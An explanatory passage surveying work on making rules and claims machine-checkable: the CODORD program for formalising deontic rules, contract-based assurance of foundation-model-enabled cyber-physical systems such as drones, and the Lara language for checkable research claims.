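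Even rules that people have already written in English are hard to turn into logic. In *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, Grosof (2024) asked whether software could do this automatically. Grosof was presenting CODORD, a DARPA program that covers obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The rule "visitors may enter with an escort or a pass before noon", for example, doesn't make clear whether a visitor with an escort may enter in the afternoon. Software that picks the wrong reading will produce valid proofs about the wrong rule, and there is usually no trusted formal version, like those in Mathlib, to compare its version with.

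For machines that move through the world, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It proposes a loop in which a foundation model suggests something, a tool checks it and any counterexample goes back to the model. It also warns that no single form of evidence, whether a proof about one part or a monitor in flight, establishes that the whole system is safe. The October paper proposes explicit contracts between the parts. For example, a contract might require a vision system to locate obstacles to within half a meter 99.9% of the time, and a proof might show that the planner avoids collisions whenever obstacles are located that accurately. A drone that makes two decisions a second makes 3,600 in a 30-minute flight, so the vision system would miss that accuracy about 3.6 times. With the contract, engineers can see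 this gap and know what to retest when someone replaces the vision system.

News and science need a checker that can handle evidence short of proof. *Beyond Natural Language* (September 2026) describes Lara, a language for writing research claims in a form that software can check. Each piece of evidence includes its source. A proof tool checks strict steps, such as arithmetic. For looser steps, the software requires answers to set questions and rejects the claim if an answer is missing. A claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, might have to state whether the trial was randomized and large enough. Other researchers can attack the evidence or the inference, and a successful reply restores the claim.

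The verdict holds only relative to the evidence and rules that people have accepted. An analyst could similarly support each step of a forecast about an oil spill with a news report. If one of the reports were false, the forecast would stand until somebody challenged it.
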